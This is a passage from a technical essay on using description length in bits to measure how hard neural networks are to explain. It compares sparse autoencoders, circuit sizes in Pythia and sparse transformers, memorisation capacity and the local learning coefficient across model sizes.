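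In three pairs of SAEs for GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and an L0 of about 31, the penalty reduced this disagreement by 10.6% to 11.4% without increasing the reconstruction error. Since the dictionary size and L0 hardly differed within a pair, the simple length formula would not distinguish the SAEs either. However, Deshpande found no improvement when the predictors could use only a few features, so the extra information was not easier for a reader to find.

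### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have ranked the same SAEs by both L0 and description length and checked the two rankings against an outside test of interpretability. In the MNIST experiment, Ayonrinde and colleagues judged the features by eye. Three of SAEBench's developers explored an evaluation based on description length, but the published benchmark's eight measures do not include it.

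Fel and colleagues come closer with artificial data, which they made by combining known factors, including lines, circles and spheres. They tested how well different dictionaries recovered each factor. Dictionaries made of blocks recovered between 93% and 97% of a factor's variance, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE. This agrees with their separate finding that blocks give shorter descriptions of a vision model's activations. But they did not measure length and recovery on the same data, so the support is only indirect.

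SAEBench also provides some indirect evidence, because it varies dictionary size, which description length counts and L0 ignores. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, automated interpretability scores generally improved, but absorption got worse for most SAE designs. Penalizing dictionary size therefore fits the absorption results but conflicts with the interpretability scores. Absorption got only slightly worse in Matryoshka SAEs, so a large dictionary need not cause much of it.

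A direct test would compare SAEs that the two measures rank differently. Suppose one has 4,096 features and an L0 of 100, another has 65,536 features and an L0 of 90, and their errors are equal. The larger one is sparser, but if each active feature's strength takes 7 bits, its code takes 2,070 bits per token, compared with 1,900 for the smaller one. SAEBench includes dictionaries of these sizes, and sparse probing could provide an independent score. The test would need many such pairs and several training runs for each, because even the most reliable version of sparse probing does not reliably distinguish similar SAEs.

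## What it would take to compare networks of different sizes

SAEBench compares many dictionaries for the same network. Researchers also want to know whether larger networks are harder to explain than smaller ones, but they can't tell from L0. Suppose one layer of a small network has an L0 of 65 and one layer of a network a hundred times larger has an L0 of 200. The two counts refer to different features, from dictionaries of different widths, and each covers a different share of its network.

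Bits seem like a better unit because every message has a length in bits, whatever it describes. A sender can explain the alarm network with a rule, GPT-2 with a dictionary and a larger model with a list of parameter components, and all three lengths will be in the same unit. The errors that an explanation leaves can be measured in bits too. But description lengths also depend on choices that researchers make before measuring, so two lengths are comparable only if those choices match.

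### Conditions for a fair comparison

The explanations of both networks have to be in the same language, since by the invariance theorem a change of language can add a constant larger than the whole explanation. Even in the same language, a wider network would get a longer explanation even if it had learned the same features as a narrower one, because each entry in an SAE dictionary has one number per activation. At 8 bits per number, an entry takes 6,144 bits for a layer with 768 activations and 32,768 bits for a layer with 4,096.

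The networks also have to be compared on the same inputs, because Gauderis and colleagues define faithfulness relative to a chosen set of inputs. Tests on ordinary text show whether an explanation fits what a network normally does, while tests that interfere with its internal states show whether the explanation correctly identifies the causes of that behavior. A larger network can often do things that a smaller one can't. If only the larger one can process French, for example, a comparison on English text leaves out an ability that accounts for part of its extra size.

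The error tolerance must be the same for both networks, and in the same units. Losing 7% of the variance in activations may hardly affect one network's predictions but seriously damage another's, so it is safer to measure error at the output. Bits per token can also mislead if the networks split text into tokens differently. An error of 0.1 bits per token is 0.025 bits per character when a token averages four characters, and 0.02 when it averages five.

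A matching tolerance can still be too loose. Suppose a small network has a loss of 3.0 bits per token and a large one has a loss of 2.9. If the large network's probabilities are correct, its predictions differ from the small network's by an average KL divergence of 0.1 bits. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, an explanation of the large network may leave out everything it learned beyond the small one. This is a realistic worry, because the short lists of parameter components in VPD lost a third of a bit per token. To learn anything about the effect of size, researchers need a tolerance well below the difference between the networks' losses.

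### How much behaviour the sum covers

Some researchers would rather not choose a tolerance, and add the bits of explanation to the bits of error instead. The total then depends on how much text the comparison covers. Take two explanations of one network. The first has 10⁶ bits and leaves 0.1 bits of error per token, and the second has 10⁸ bits and leaves 0.01. The totals are equal when

10⁶ + 0.1 N = 10⁸ + 0.01 N,

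which gives N = 1.1 billion tokens.

| Tokens covered | Total with the short explanation | Total with the long explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.1 million bits | 100 million bits |
| 1.1 billion | 111 million bits | 111 million bits |
| 15 trillion | 1,500 billion bits | 150 billion bits |

The last row uses a realistic amount of training text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters that takes up about 32 gigabytes and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Those 32 gigabytes are 256 billion bits, or 0.017 bits per training token. If the sum covers all the training text, a plain copy of the weights is therefore a better "explanation" than any that leaves more than 0.017 bits of error per token.

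This dependence makes sense in statistics, where more data justify a more detailed model, but a network has no fixed dataset. Two networks' totals are comparable only if they cover the same amount of text, and even then a different amount could reverse the ranking. Fixing the allowed error and minimising the explanation's length avoids this problem, but the ranking may then change with the error allowed. Reporting the length of each network's shortest known explanation at several error levels would at least make such a reversal visible.

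### Total length and relative length

Suppose two networks meet all these conditions, and researchers find the following lengths (the figures are invented).

| | Network S | Network L |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, at 8 bits each | 8 × 10⁸ bits | 8 × 10¹⁰ bits |
| Explanation | 10⁸ bits | 2 × 10⁹ bits |
| Explanation as a share of the weights | 12.5% | 2.5% |

L's explanation is 20 times longer than S's in total but five times shorter relative to its weights. The total length is how much a reader would have to take in to understand the whole network. A long novel of a million characters carries very roughly a million bits, so S's explanation would fill a hundred novels and L's two thousand. The relative length shows how much the explanation compresses the network, and by that measure researchers have found more regularity in L. The total matters to someone auditing L before its release, while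 the ratio is more useful to a scientist studying whether training makes large networks more orderly.

The ratio has its own weakness, because the number of bits in the weights depends on their storage format. Morris and colleagues found that networks with 32-bit weights could memorise only about 9% more than networks with 16-bit weights. Switching from 16 to 32 bits would halve the ratio while hardly changing the network. Adding weights that do nothing would also lower it. Neither figure measures how much a reader needs to know to understand a single output, which could be about the same for both networks if L uses only a small part of its machinery at a time.

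### The bits that stored facts require

Total length must grow with the amount of factual information a network can recall. Suppose a network correctly recalls F bits of unrelated facts, and an explanation reproduces this recall. A receiver could then recover the facts from the explanation. Since unrelated facts don't compress, the explanation must contain about F bits.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the founding year of an institution as an example of incompressible knowledge. If the year is known only to lie between 1500 and 2025, there are about 500 possibilities, so specifying it takes about 9 bits. A network that stores the founding years of ten million institutions therefore holds about 90 million bits of such knowledge, and understanding how it looks up the years would not shorten the list.

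Several groups have measured how much information a network can store. Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style networks on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence contained 704 bits. They computed how many bits it would take to send the sequences to a receiver who has the trained network, and counted the reduction from the original size as memorised information. As the dataset grew, this reduction levelled off at about 3.5 bits per parameter for 16-bit weights and 3.8 for 32-bit weights.

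Other setups give lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for another family of transformers. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured small sets of weights added to existing language models and found 2.0 bits per added weight in one set. Training may not use a network's full capacity, so these figures are lower limits on it.

A more recent study seems at first to undermine the argument. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorise a set of random facts, each linking a subject and a relation to an object. The width needed grew only logarithmically with the number of facts. For the largest set, 49,920 facts, the network needed 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for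 every token.

But those facts contain about 700,000 bits, and 4,617 parameters at 32 bits each can hold only 148,000. So most of the information must be in the embedding table, which had a separate entry for every subject and object and made up 99% of the network. Counting every parameter, Basareh and colleagues found between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest sets of facts, with signs of levelling off. One part of a network can therefore store information more efficiently without the whole network exceeding the limit.

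At 2 bits per parameter, L could hold 2 × 10¹⁰ bits of facts, ten times the length of its explanation. If both networks were full of unrelated facts, L's explanation could reproduce at most a tenth of L's facts, and S's explanation at most half of S's. With 8-bit weights, a network filled this way has a relative length of at least 25%, whatever its size.

Capacity is only a limit, so a large network trained on few facts could still have a short explanation. In practice, though, larger networks know more. Li put 1,400 factual questions, from well-known to very obscure, to language models of known size. Across 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. Newer models showed no measurable advantage over older ones of the same size, whereas reasoning and other skills have been fitting into smaller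 and smaller networks. This supports the distinction between knowledge, which needs capacity, and skills, which can be compressed, although the percentage of correct answers doesn't measure F in bits.

Averaging the error over all tokens can hide the effect entirely. If founding years come up once in every 100,000 tokens, an explanation that omits all ten million of them adds about 9/100,000 = 0.00009 bits of error per token, well within a tolerance of 0.01 bits. The explanation needs the 90 million bits for those years only if researchers test recall directly or use a much stricter tolerance.

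### Counting structure apart from incidental content

One could object that a list of founding years doesn't make a network hard to understand. A reader who knows how the network stores and retrieves facts might reasonably treat the facts themselves as an appendix. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a formal way to make this distinction in 1974. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, illustrate it with observations of the planets. A short program for the observations has one part for the laws of gravity, which is meaningful information, and another for the particular positions, which is accidental.

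For data x, the structure function is

h(α) = the smallest value of log₂ |A|, over all sets A that contain x and take at most α bits to describe.

The set A acts as the model, and log₂ |A| is the number of bits needed to pick out x within it. For the founding years, a few hundred bits are enough to describe the set of all lists of ten million entries, each a year between 1500 and 2025. Picking the right list then takes 90 million bits. Writing one actual year into the model makes it 9 bits longer and reduces the remaining choice by 9 bits, so the total stays the same. The model has captured all the structure once each further bit added to it saves only one bit in picking out x. By this measure, a network that stores ten million founding years has no more structure than one that stores a thousand, apart from the few bits that state the length of the list.

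With unlimited computing time, however, almost everything in real data would count as accidental. *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024) shows that the structure function is flat for every string that carries little information about which programs eventually halt, and no ordinary process produces much of that information. The paper concludes that two-part codes need a restricted class of models.

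Epiplexity supplies such a restriction by limiting the running time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* considers all programs that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time T, and picks the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The length of P* is the epiplexity, and the remaining term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much of the data still looks random to an observer with that much time. The output of a good pseudo-random generator has almost no epiplexity and nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy, even though a short program produces it.

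Another test of the measure used cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. Language models were trained to predict the result after 48 steps. One rule gave simple, repetitive patterns, with little epiplexity or entropy. A second gave results that the models never learned to predict, so it had high entropy and no epiplexity. A third rule, no longer than the others, gave partly predictable results, and the models kept finding more structure in them as training went on.

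Nobody can compute epiplexity exactly, so the paper offers two estimates. The easier one is the area under a network's loss curve above its final loss. A more rigorous one adds up the bits needed to guide a student network with text generated by a teacher, but it takes two to ten times as long. The first estimate is typically several times larger than the second, so comparing two networks would require using the same method for both. In either case, P* is a trained network. Its length measures how much structure the data contain, but a readable account of that structure could be much longer or shorter.

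Facts that recur also count as structure. A founding year that comes up once takes 9 bits whether the sender puts it in the model or in the corrections. If it comes up a thousand times, putting it in the model saves almost 9,000 bits. Whether a fact counts as structure therefore depends, again, on how much text the comparison covers.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, build a theory of language models on this observation. As a model's size limit rises, the additional bits are best used first for syntax, which helps with every sentence, then for common facts, then for rarer ones. They confirmed the order for facts by training networks of different sizes on facts with unequal frequencies. In their theory, the bits needed for syntax stay roughly constant as the text grows, while those needed for knowledge can grow as Nᵃ, where N is the number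 of sentences and a is between 0 and 1. If a is 0.5, a hundred times as much text requires ten times as many bits for knowledge. The structural part of a large network's description would then also be longer than a small network's, mostly because of facts.

Researchers can still decide what counts as a procedure and what counts as a fact, then report the length of the procedures and of the table of facts separately. Suppose S's 10⁸ bits consist of 9 × 10⁷ for procedures and 10⁷ for facts, while L's 2 × 10⁹ consist of 10⁸ for procedures and 1.9 × 10⁹ for facts. Almost all of the twentyfold difference would then come from facts, and L's procedures would be only 11% longer. But facts and procedures overlap. Basareh and colleagues found that networks could be narrower when the facts followed rules, for instance when "A is B's sibling" always came with "B is A's sibling". An explanation can likewise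 replace half of such a table with one rule, so how the total length divides between procedures and facts depends on how hard someone looked for rules.

### Upper bounds on both sides

Since no algorithm can find the shortest program in general, every reported length is the length of the shortest explanation found so far. According to *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022), a program can keep lowering its upper bound on the structure function until it reaches the right value, but it can't determine when it has done so. The same applies to the total length of a two-part code.

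To show that network L is harder to explain than network S, one needs an explanation of S and a proof that L has no explanation as short. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* cites a theorem by Gregory Chaitin that makes such a proof almost impossible. Any given system of mathematics has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, and cannot prove that the complexity of any particular string exceeds it. Researchers might have a 2 × 10⁹-bit explanation of L and be unable to prove that no 10,000-bit explanation exists.

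An experimenter can avoid this problem by training the network on random facts. If coin tosses generate F bits of facts, the chance that those facts have a description more than 50 bits shorter than F is below one in 2⁵⁰. This bound is probabilistic, so it doesn't conflict with Chaitin's theorem. If L recalls 10⁹ such bits, any explanation that reproduces this recall almost certainly has about 10⁹ bits or more. L is then harder to explain in full than S, which has a known explanation of 10⁸ bits. No comparable method exists for the procedures a network learns, which are more interesting than the facts it memorizes.

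When description length is measured with a search procedure, a difference between two networks may come only from the search. The description that Shaw and colleagues found by training was more than 3,000 times longer than the one they built by hand, a far bigger gap than the factor of 20 between S and L. They saw a similar failure in a two-layer network that only had to copy its input. Training had produced a code for the weights with a single cluster of likely values, whereas the short solution uses several narrow clusters.

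A poor search can also produce a false trend with size. Basareh and colleagues repeated their experiment but tuned only the learning rate and batch size. The number of parameters needed outside the embedding table then appeared to grow roughly as the number of facts to the power of 1.5, and facts that followed rules appeared to need networks as wide as random facts did. Both findings disappeared with a more thorough search.

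A larger network may take more effort to find a short description for, so spending the same effort on both networks is not enough. A better check would be to build the same short program into a small and a large network and see whether the search recovers it equally well from both. If the search finds a description close to the program's length in the small network but one a hundred times that length in the large network, a similar gap between two trained networks is weak evidence that the larger one needs a longer description.

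### Testing whether two networks share an interpretation

Another approach is to ask whether one explanation fits both networks, without measuring its length or even writing it down. Sun and Toneva (2026) call this interpretive equivalence in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They define an interpretation as an abstract algorithm, and its implementations as the networks that carry it out. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

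Nobody can list all the implementations, so their test takes samples:

1. Find the parts of each network that do not matter for the task, and alter them. The result is a variant that still follows the same algorithm.
2. Measure how well a linear map can turn one network's internal representations into another's.
3. Check whether each network is closer to its own variant than to the other network.
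4. Repeat this n times for both networks, count the number of times s that the variant is closer, and compute the score 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the variant is always closer, s is 2n and the score is 0. If it is closer only half the time, the representations don't distinguish the networks, and the score is 1.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on a task with known answers. They wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, compiled them into transformers, and made 100 variants of each. Variants of the same algorithm scored high. The four algorithms that sort the list first averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the two that use counting.

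For real language models completing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", average scores were 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters came out as equivalent, which agrees with earlier studies of their circuits. So for this task, someone could study the small model and apply the explanation to one about 17 times larger.

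Two networks can be equivalent in this sense and still have descriptions of different lengths. The earlier studies also found that larger models use more components for the same algorithm. Describing the algorithm takes the same number of bits for both models, but an explanation that identifies the components carrying out each step will be longer for the larger one. Reporting the two lengths separately would show whether the extra bits describe a new algorithm or just more components carrying out the same one.

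The result also depends on how abstract the interpretation is. "The network predicts the right name" fits every network that succeeds at the task, so all of those networks are equivalent at that level of abstraction. Sun and Toneva measure how much implementations of the same interpretation can differ by the largest distance between any two of them, which they call interpretive compression. They prove that similar representations guarantee similar interpretations only up to an error that grows with this distance. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that, even within a single network, several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and several interpretations could fit the same circuit. Two teams could therefore report different description lengths for the same network because they had described different but equally accurate algorithms.

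The test requires knowing which parts of each network are irrelevant to the task, though it doesn't require an explanation. For the language models, Sun and Toneva took this information from the earlier circuit studies. Finding the irrelevant parts takes more computation in larger networks, and for next-token prediction in general, a search may find that the whole network is relevant. The test then couldn't be run, because there would be nothing to alter.

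## What has been measured across model sizes

Nobody seems to have compared networks of different sizes under all of these conditions. Some of the closest studies cover a wide range of sizes but measure only the weights. Others measure explanations but let the error or the search effort differ between networks.

### How precisely the weights must be stated

The widest range of sizes is in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* by Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025). They studied the Pythia family of language models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. Their measure of complexity is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes how much room there is around a trained network's weights. Take all the nearby settings of the weights whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as

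V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ,

where c is a constant and the exponent λ is the LLC. (The full formula has an extra logarithmic factor.) A sender who may transmit any setting in the region needs about λ log₂(1/ε) bits, plus a constant.

Suppose a model has two weights. If the loss rises in every direction, the region is an ellipse whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the second weight has no effect, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to the square root of ε, so λ is ½. Dividing the tolerance ε by 1,024 adds 10 bits in the first case and 5 in the second.

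In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, λ is d/2. Neural networks are "singular", meaning that many settings of the weights give the same predictions, and their λ can be far lower. Urdshals and colleagues proved that a two-part code for n data points can come within

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant

of the length achieved by someone who knows the true distribution, where m is a whole number that also depends on the shape of the region. Classical MDL has (d/2) log n in place of the first two terms. The proof assumes that data points are independent and that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly, which is at best approximately true of text.

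Nobody can compute λ for a large network, so the researchers estimated it by taking random steps near the trained weights and measuring the average rise in loss. They then checked the estimates by compressing the networks. In the main test, they rounded every weight to a limited set of evenly spaced values and looked for the fewest values that kept the rise in loss within 0.5 nats (about 0.7 bits) per token. A network with a higher λ should need more values.

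Across checkpoints saved during each model's training, the number of values needed rose linearly with the LLC, and the fits explained at least 98% of the variance. This is less impressive than it sounds. The fits leave out some checkpoints, and the theory predicts a straight line for the logarithm of the number of values rather than the number itself. Both quantities also rise during training, so plotting the number of values against the training step gives much the same result.

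The relation was weaker for other kinds of compression:

- When they replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, networks with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less compression, but for the 6.9-billion-parameter model the trend went flat late in training.
- Random noise in proportion to each weight gave the expected pattern, while noise of the same size for every weight gave a more complicated one.
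- Removing random attention heads gave curves too uneven to compare with the LLC at all.

These results are also weak evidence about the effect of model size, because the estimates are comparable only within one model. They depend on the sampling settings, and the step size had to be over 300 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. Across the whole family, the estimates are in the hundreds, which the researchers consider unrealistic. At a tolerance of 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so a λ of 300 would suggest about 300 bits for the weights, enough to store 33 founding years. The formula leaves out a constant, which may account for part of the discrepancy.

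Even a perfect estimate would measure the length of a description of the network, not of an explanation of it. Rounding the weights shortens the description but leaves every neuron and connection in place, so a reader has as much left to work out as before. The description can also be longer than the explanation. For example, an alarm network may need finely tuned weights to follow a rule that takes 16 bits to state.

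In 2026, Yang and colleagues proved a bound that also concerns the network alone. They showed that the description length of the trained weights is at most the prequential regret, which is the remainder that Blier and Ollivier suggested. The bound applies to a code that gives short descriptions to weights that the training procedure often produces. If training could end in any of 2ᵏ equally likely networks, depending on the labels, identifying one would take k bits.

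The regret also includes a penalty for poor predictions early in training. A large network that learns quickly could therefore have a lower regret than a small one that learns slowly, even if its weights take more bits to describe. The proof needs the trained network to fit its labels well without memorising them so thoroughly that they can be recovered from the weights. Yang and colleagues say the assumption of a near-perfect fit might not hold in large-scale pretraining. They tested the regret on 639 image classifiers of varying depth to study generalisation, and did not report how the regret changed with size. For three badly underfitted networks, the regret was negative and so could not serve as a bound.

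### Circuits in networks trained to be sparse

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) measured something much closer to an explanation in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

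They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it:

1. Attach an on-off switch to every node, meaning each neuron, each attention channel, and each point where a layer reads from or writes to the shared stream of activations.
2. Train the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible. A node that is switched off stays at its average activation.
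3. Choose the number of nodes at which the loss is exactly 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation.
4. Count the edges, which are the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes, and take the geometric mean over the 20 tasks.

This procedure holds the error fixed for every network, measured in the same units and on the same tasks. At any given task loss, a sparse model had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with similar pretraining loss.

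Setting more weights to zero in a network of fixed size made the circuits smaller but the network less capable. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed also made the circuits smaller, but it made the network more capable. Longer training generally lowered the pretraining loss but made the circuits larger.

The result for wider networks shows that a network's description can get longer while the explanations of its behavior get shorter. Gao and colleagues note that specifying which weights are nonzero takes on the order of L0 × log N bits, where L0 is the number of nonzero weights and N is the total number of weights. For a million nonzero weights, that comes to about 8.1 million bits if N is 100 million and 11.4 million if N is a billion. The wider network takes more bits to describe, but its circuits for the 20 tasks have fewer edges. Identifying one of the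 million nonzero weights takes 20 bits in either network, so the explanations are also shorter in bits.

To check whether the smaller circuits are also easier to understand, the researchers spent about a day studying each of three circuits. The one for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the answer to the end of the string. The circuit for nested lists estimates depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. If so, a long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, both in this model and in dense models of similar ability. The three circuits are a favourable sample because the researchers picked them for their apparent simplicity.

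The trend may not extend to large models. Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of equal ability, and the researchers have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They expect complex behaviour in more capable models to require extremely large circuits, and they think some of it may have no simple description. They also call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. More nonzero weights generally improved another measure, which is whether features can be reduced to on and off without harming the task.

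A successor study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026), does not use hand-written tasks. The researchers removed single weights from four models and had a language model write a short Python function predicting where in a text each weight matters. A function passes if restoring the weight only where the function applies recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%. On text that the language model had not seen, 15.0% of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model reliably had a function that passed.

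The figures were 9.6% for a sparse model and 1.5% for a dense model with the same architecture. This is the cleanest comparison, because the fourth model, Pythia-70M (0.4%), also differs in its training data. The study did not vary model size or measure the length of the functions. A sparse transformer has tens of thousands of nonzero weights, so a complete account of this kind would need tens of thousands of functions, and no good function is known for most of the weights.

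### One copying task in five Pythia models

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether models use different circuits for common and rare words, but it also reports circuit sizes for five ordinary networks from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model is given five words, then a target word, then ten other words, then the first five again, and has to predict the target.

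Their circuits consist of connections between attention heads and MLP layers. A search algorithm replaces the signal in each connection, one at a time, with the signal from a corrupted prompt. It removes the connection if this changes the output by less than some threshold. The table gives the circuits the researchers used to choose a threshold for each model. The bits are the length of the list of kept connections, log₂ C(all connections, kept connections). The last column gives the number of connections kept with the same threshold, 0.00063, for all five models.

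| Model | All connections | Kept | KL divergence from the full model | Bits | Kept at the same threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 436 | 0.24 | 1,205 | 590 |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 1,396 | 0.28 | 6,121 | 1,396 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 3,444 | 0.29 | 20,518 | 2,073 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 939 | 0.48 | 4,489 | 1,425 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 2,097 | 0.50 | 14,018 | 2,097 |

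The lengths increase with the number of connections, which depends on the number of layers and heads, so they do not rise steadily with the number of parameters. Pythia-1B has more parameters than Pythia-410M but fewer layers and heads, so its list is less than a quarter as long. However, its heads and layers are wider, and the list does not describe what happens inside them.

Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B are the fairest pair to compare because they have the same number of connections. The larger model seems to have the shorter explanation, but its error is also much larger. At the same threshold, the circuits are almost equal in size, with 2,073 and 2,097 connections. At the next stricter threshold, the larger model keeps 3,770 and the smaller one 3,444. Equal thresholds do not guarantee equal total error, so even for this pair it is unclear which explanation is shorter. The chosen thresholds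 do not resolve this, because the researchers selected them partly by the circuit size they expected for each model.

Many of the kept connections are also optional. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits for five sets of words and found that they differed in structure but did the same job. The connections common to all five sets made up 65% of an average circuit in the smallest model and 15% in the largest. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the sets were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The lists of connections are therefore longer than they need to be, perhaps more so for larger models. The search also used fewer examples for larger models, with 64 for Pythia-1.4B compared with 256 for the two smallest models.

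Changing the search method can change the result by more than any difference in the table. In *Query Circuits* (2025), one method found a circuit of 5,000 connections in Llama-3-8B that reproduced the model's answer to a given level, while a standard method could not reach that level with 300,000 connections.

Description length also depends on the choice of unit. For Gemma-2-2B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports circuits averaging 226 SAE features or 2,242 neurons for the same tasks. Naming a feature takes at most about 3 bits more than naming a neuron, so the list of features is also far shorter in bits, but only if the dictionary that defines the features is not counted.

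Model size seems to make almost no difference to description length when the unit is the attention head. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports 3 to 11 heads for induction, the kind of copying in the Pythia task, in models from 124 million to about a billion active parameters. Naming those heads takes 18 to 69 bits. The models come from several families, and one of the smaller models, Pythia-410M, has the largest count. However, these counts treat every head as a single item, even though heads in wider models contain more weights.

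Only Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, study models as large as 70 billion parameters. They report circuits of 49 to 347 features that preserve 91% of performance on modular arithmetic. Their circuits leave out attention heads, and their dictionaries miss 15% to 20% of the variance. They also acknowledge that they validated the circuits with the same kind of intervention they used to find them. These limitations make the figures weak evidence that large models have short explanations.

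### Dictionaries for larger networks

Most work on how sparse autoencoders (SAEs) scale varies the SAE rather than the network under study. In 2024, Leo Gao and others at OpenAI fitted a power law for an SAE's reconstruction error as a function of its dictionary size and the number of active features. According to *The Geometric Wall* (2026), they fitted it at a single layer of GPT-4. Error varies a lot between layers of the same network. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 models, one part of the error stayed about the same when the dictionary grew tenfold. An SAE may therefore be unable to meet a strict error tolerance at some layers, whatever its size.

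The amount of training data for the SAE also matters, because a large network will look harder to describe than it is if its SAE has seen too little data. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) models how reconstruction depends on dictionary size and on the variety of activations in the training set, at fixed sparsity. *AdaptiveK* (2025) does vary the network, with SAEs for eight language models from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, but the models come from five families and differ in training data as well as size.

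Converting such results into bits with the formula L0 × (B + log₂ D) requires L0 and the dictionary size D at equal error for each network. None of these studies reports both at equal error for a single model family. Uddin and colleagues gave each layer eight times as many features as it has activations, which makes 6,144 for the smallest GPT-2 and 65,536 for Llama-70B. With 7 bits for its strength, an active feature takes 19.6 bits in the small model and 23 in the large one. The large network is about 600 times larger but needs only 17% more bits per active feature, so any big difference in code length would have to come from L0.

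The dictionaries themselves grow much faster. At 8 bits per number and one dictionary per layer, they take about 450 million bits for GPT-2 (48% of the bits in its weights) and 340 billion for Llama-70B (61%). These shares are similar because both models' dictionaries follow the rule of eight features per activation. Using four would halve both shares.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to report the length of an explanation at a fixed error across one family of models. ARC's account of very small networks stops working somewhere between 32 and 432 parameters, and Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed one language model with 67 million parameters.

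The Pythia models would suit a study of how description length changes with model size, because they were trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. Researchers would apply the same explanation method to every size, check the search with planted programs, and report the description length, including any dictionary, at several levels of output error.

Roughly comparing the models at equal KL divergence would take little new work, because Bayat Makou and colleagues already ran their search at 11 thresholds for each of the five models. Plotting circuit length against KL divergence for these runs would show how many bits each model needs at a divergence of, say, 0.3. The comparison would cover only one copying task and would still leave out what happens inside the heads and layers.

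Another version avoids comparing sizes by using checkpoints of one model, between which LLC estimates are comparable. Researchers could measure explanation length at the same checkpoints. Gao and colleagues found that longer training tends to enlarge the circuits of sparse models, and the LLC of most Pythia models rises smoothly during training, so the two may well rise together. If they were still correlated after controlling for training step, the compressibility of a network's weights would give some indication of how long its explanation has to be. If circuits stayed the same size or shrank while the LLC rose, the LLC would be a poor guide to interpretability, however well it predicts how far someone can compress the model.
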